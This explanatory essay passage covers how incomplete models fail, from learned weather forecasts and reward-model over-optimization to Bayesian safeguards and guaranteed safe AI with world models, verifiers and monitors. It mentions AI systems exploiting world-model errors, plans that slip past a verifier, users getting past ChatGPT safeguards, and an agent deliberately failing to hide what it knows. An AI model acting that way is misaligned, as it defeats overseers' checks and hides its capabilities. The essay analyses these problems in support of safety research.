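The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The learned model has a grid spacing of about 28 kilometres, compared with about 9 for the physics-based model. The Centre reports that the learned model is up to 20% more accurate on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But it still depends on physics-based modelling, which helped reconstruct the past weather it learned from and helps estimate the current state it starts from.

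Record-breaking weather is harder for learned models to forecast. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts of heat, cold and wind more extreme than anything in the training data for that place. The physics-based model beat the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. More recent models may do better, but one would expect this pattern, because learned models rely on past examples while the physics-based model uses equations that also hold in record-breaking weather.

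A gap in the training data leads to a gap in the model only if the rest of the data contains nothing similar that can fill it. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of another model, FourCastNet, and found that it could no longer forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, so it had learned something general about strong storms from other parts of the world.

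### Learning unfamiliar rules

What a network learns in training is fixed by the time people use it, but a system can still work out new rules while it runs. The ARC Prize Foundation tests this with *ARC-AGI-3*, released in March 2026. The system enters a small game without instructions and must find out by experiment what its actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, and a system's score depends on how efficiently it solves them compared with people.

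The best of the leading models scored 0.5% in March. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Astra's score is from the foundation's standard set-up, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in another set-up, with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. Much of Astra's remaining difficulty in the standard set-up therefore seems to have come from keeping track of what it had already found out.

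Current systems can thus now handle unfamiliar environments of this size. But the games are small enough for a person to work out in one sitting, and they respond to every action immediately. A system can't learn about a record heatwave by experimenting in the same way, because it can't cause one.

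## What incomplete models mean for building and supervising AI systems

A weather model that underestimates record heat may have had the wrong training, or it may be too small to do better. To distinguish these causes, engineers can ask whether a different program on the same computer would avoid the failure. Different training helped the Manhattan taxi networks handle detours and helped a small network learn Newton's forces, but no training will enable a computer with 10 bits of memory to keep track of 30 traffic lights. Engineers can correct faulty training, but if a system is too small, they can only enlarge it or limit the damage from its errors.

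### When every hypothesis is false

An embedded agent's hypotheses usually don't include the truth. The agent that thought a coin must land heads either 60% or 40% of the time had this problem, and a fair coin kept it swinging between the two beliefs. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads 55% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, there will be about 100 more heads than tails, and the odds in favour of 60% will be about 1.5¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁷, to one, so the agent will be practically certain of something false. If it can pay 58 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar on heads, it will expect to gain 2 cents per ticket but will lose 3 on average, and it won't correct its belief however much it loses.

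According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk in 1966 was the first to study what happens to Bayesian beliefs in such cases as data accumulate. They typically settle on the hypothesis with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth,

Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

where p(x) is the true probability of observation x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.005 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.046 for the 40% one. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the result to far larger families of hypotheses. It does need further assumptions, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) showed with examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*.

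The closest hypothesis can be badly wrong about what matters most, because the divergence is an average over everything the agent observes. Suppose a system records each day whether a drawbridge is up at eight o'clock, which happens on half of all days, and whether the safety barrier fails, which happens on one day in 1,000. It compares two theories. The first has the correct probability for the bridge but puts the chance of a barrier failure at one in a million. The second has the correct probability for a barrier failure but puts the chance that the bridge is up at 60%. If the bridge is up on 500 of the first 1,000 days and the barrier fails once, the odds favour the first theory by about two million to one. The failure shifts the odds towards the second theory by a factor of 1,000, but the first theory's slightly better predictions about the bridge, accumulated over all 1,000 days, outweigh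 that.

This matters for a safeguard that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They compare a system's theories to a committee in which one member is right but nobody knows which. If the committee always went by its most pessimistic member, it would never underestimate a risk. To allow for some theories being more plausible than others, their system picks the theory with the highest value of

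(probability of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory),

and blocks an action if that theory makes harm too likely. They prove that with enough independent observations, the chosen theory's estimate of the risk is at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires the true theory to be among those the system considers.

In the bridge example, more data make the safeguard worse. If the system starts with equal odds, it first uses the wary theory and gets the risk right. After 1,000 days, the product is about one in a million for the calm theory and one in two billion for the wary one, so the system switches to the calm theory and underestimates the risk by a factor of a thousand.

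Better design can remove much of the false confidence. Under the 60% hypothesis, the chance of 550 or fewer heads in 1,000 tosses is less than one in a thousand, so a routine check would show that neither hypothesis fits. The barrier failure would be just as surprising under the calm theory. But a system that discovers all its theories are wrong still doesn't have a better one, and if the truth is too large to store, any replacement will also be wrong somewhere.

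Honesty doesn't solve this problem either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that learns only to explain a fixed body of data and gets no reward for the effects of its answers. The paper argues that the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to be dangerous, and that nothing in its training favours such a rare pattern. This argument addresses hidden goals, but the paper's guarantee is relative to what the predictor could reasonably conclude from its data. It excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, so an honest predictor could still rely on a theory that wrongly predicts no harm.

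### Planning that favours a model's mistakes

Even if forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, an agent that chooses the option with the best forecast tends to choose one that is worse than forecast. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good routes, and its estimate of each route's travel time has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one minute. On average, the route it chooses will look about 2.5 minutes faster than it is. With a million routes, the difference is 4.9 minutes. A faster computer makes this worse if the planner uses it to compare more routes without estimating each one more accurately.

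All of that planner's routes are equally good, so its choice only turns out worse than estimated. Picking the route with the highest estimate leads to worse choices when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the planner correctly estimates that ten familiar routes each save exactly one minute, while 90 unfamiliar routes save nothing and their estimates have the same one-minute errors as before. At least one unfamiliar route will almost certainly look better than the familiar ones, so the planner will choose a worse route nearly every time.

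A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form

(predicted reward) − λ × (uncertainty),

where a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. If λ is 3 and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the error, the planner takes a familiar route more than 99% of the time. The price is that it also misses good opportunities. An unfamiliar route that really saved three minutes would beat the familiar ones only about 16% of the time.

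The same thing happens when an agent learns inside a world model. As *RENEW* (2026) explains, the agent can discover transitions that the model gets wrong and use them to earn rewards that don't exist in reality, which researchers call *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that if the agent can adjust its policy slightly in every direction, any model that ranks any policy above another is exploitable unless its ranking is exactly right. If some small adjustment improves the predicted result but worsens the real one, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the model's ranking must match the real one. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

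The theorem doesn't show that the mistakes are large, or that an agent will find them. The paper therefore also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large mistakes become possible. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total variation, so that no event's probability is wrong by more than δ. If the agent's effective horizon (one divided by the share of value that a reward loses with each step of delay) is no more than

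1 + 1/√δ,

then the model never prefers one policy by more than one unit of reward when the other is really better by more than one unit. For δ = 0.01 the safe horizon is 11 steps, and for δ = 0.0001 it is 101. To plan ten times as far, the agent needs a model about a hundred times as accurate. Since errors in estimated probabilities usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations, that takes roughly 10,000 times as much data. More computing speed lets the agent plan further but doesn't make it any safer to do so.

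Short plans seem to work in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Its predicted and actual rewards differed little when it had to swing up a jointed pendulum, but this was only one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes a more flexible limit, which ends an imagined sequence when the model's uncertainty about it gets too high.

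A similar problem arises in language models with reward models, the networks that many developers train to predict which answers people prefer. People tend to prefer longer answers, for example, so a reward model may learn to favour length for its own sake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, who optimized language models against one reward model and used another to stand in for people's real preferences. As they optimized harder, the first model's score rose further above the second's, and eventually the second score usually fell while the first kept rising. This happened both when they trained the language model and when they only picked the highest-scoring of many answers.

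*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) attributes over-optimization to standard training methods that treat the estimated reward as exact. One alternative is to use several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores differ. Suppose four models score one answer 9, 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6, 6 and 6. The first answer wins on the average, 7 against 6, but the second wins if the system uses the lowest score or subtracts a tenth of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes these three rules and argues for a single model that predicts a range of possible rewards.

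Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of error, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If none of them has seen a barrier fail, they may all confidently predict that it won't. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also penalizes uncertainty when choosing among many answers, and proves that this helps in a simplified setting that isn't meant to model language realistically. Better training can thus make exploitation rarer and less harmful, but an agent with an imperfect model and many possible policies will still rank some of them wrongly.

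### Learning after deployment

If the big world hypothesis is true of a task, the agent may be too small to store the best policy. The alternative, which Lewandowski and colleagues call *tracking*, is to keep updating an approximate solution. Suppose a device can store only one number, its forecast of the daily delay at a bridge. The delay is 10 minutes in the summer half of the year and 30 in the winter half. If the device always forecasts 20, it is wrong by 10 minutes every day. If it forecasts yesterday's delay instead, it is wrong on only two days a year. A larger device could store both delays and a calendar, and could then stop learning until the delays changed.

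The drawback is that earlier tests may no longer apply. Suppose a company tests a program 3,000 times and finds no failures. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 uses would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so the company can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower. But if the program changes itself overnight, the company has tested only the earlier version. A system that keeps notes instead of changing its parameters has a similar problem. With 1,000 bits of notes, it can start work in any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and a test with blank notes covers only one.

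Stopping a system from learning doesn't keep its test results valid forever, because the world changes too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. Other drivers then get used to the car and start to drive more aggressively around it, while a frozen program would keep driving as before.

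Designers can compromise by restricting what the system may learn. A robot might update its map of a building while a separate, unchanging program limits its speed. Designers can also approve a system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes this idea from Dalrymple and colleagues. The honest predictor that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe is much more restricted, since the results of its own answers must never guide its training. This removes one way a system could acquire hidden goals, but it also prevents the most direct kind of learning from mistakes.

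### Guarantees that depend on a world model

The people who supervise an AI system are bounded agents too, and they can't check everything it might do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's testers spent months on it before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. They propose an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three parts:

- a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs;
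- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. The world model can be incomplete, but it must be detailed enough to express the specification and must cover every effect relevant to it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by the safety they would offer. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited are higher, and models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are higher still. The highest level has no world model, because the proof holds in every possible world.

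Any other proof is only as good as its model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in 10,000 and one step per second, this guarantees 70% after an hour and only 0.02% after a day. The real risk may be much lower, since most errors in a model won't cause harm. But it may be higher if ε was measured on ordinary behaviour. A capable AI system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find those for which the model is wrong, just as the planner chose routes that errors made look better than they were, so the limit on ε has to hold for the steps the system actually chooses.

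### Can anyone write an adequate model?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs of safety can cover only rough approximations of the physical world. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave a failure rate of around 40%. Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model because they involve people. A map of one millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone who proves a system safe in a model still has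 to show that the model matches the world. He would therefore rather study the specific threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then look for false assumptions, although some may still go unnoticed.

A better reply is that a model can be simple and still err on the safe side. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be correct without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, by proving that the system is safe whatever people do within a stated range. Suppose a car's model assumes that pedestrians may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. At 10 metres per second,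 with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs two seconds to stop, so it has to allow for anyone within 6 metres of its path. At half the speed, it needs one second and has to allow for 3 metres. The car needs no model of what pedestrians want, but it has to drive very slowly through a crowd, and the proof fails if anyone moves faster than 3 metres per second, as a cyclist might.

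A monitor can check for such surprises and hand control to a simpler, more cautious program. The verifier then only has to prove that, over the next few steps, the main program will never get into a situation from which the backup can't recover. This works for a car that can stop safely, but it is less useful against harm that can't be undone or that the monitor can't detect.

Supervisors can also restrict guarantees to domains they can model well. For example, a comment on Dickson's essay points out that proving a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's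 director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that it no longer made sense to train special ones for this purpose. The programme turned to building better tools for writing models and proofs. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), his successor Nora Ammann says the programme will focus initially on cybersecurity. She also thinks a timely international agreement on checking powerful AI this way is less likely than before.

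Software is a promising place to start because its rules are written down. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard. This is good evidence for guarantees about software, but it does little to resolve Dickson's doubts about modelling whole societies.

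If AI systems write the proofs, a small program can check them, but people still have to judge the specifications and the assumptions. An auditor who spends a minute on each rule in a world model with 10,000 rules needs about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Checking every pair of rules for unexpected interactions, at a minute per pair, would take her about 95 years without a break. A supervisor may therefore need a short model, or one that divides into separate parts, even when the AI system does not. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that for complex things such as human behaviour, a model that people can understand may have to be less accurate.

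Supervisors might be able to get the model from the AI system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. A theorem by Richens and colleagues supports this by showing how to recover transition probabilities from a capable agent's choices. But the method works poorly for rare accidents. If an event has a probability of one in a million, even guaranteeing an error no larger than that probability requires goals with about two million sub-goals. The agent also has to try its best to achieve the goals, so one that failed on purpose could hide what it knew. And the method would produce a long list of probabilities, which supervisors would have to simplify before they could check it.
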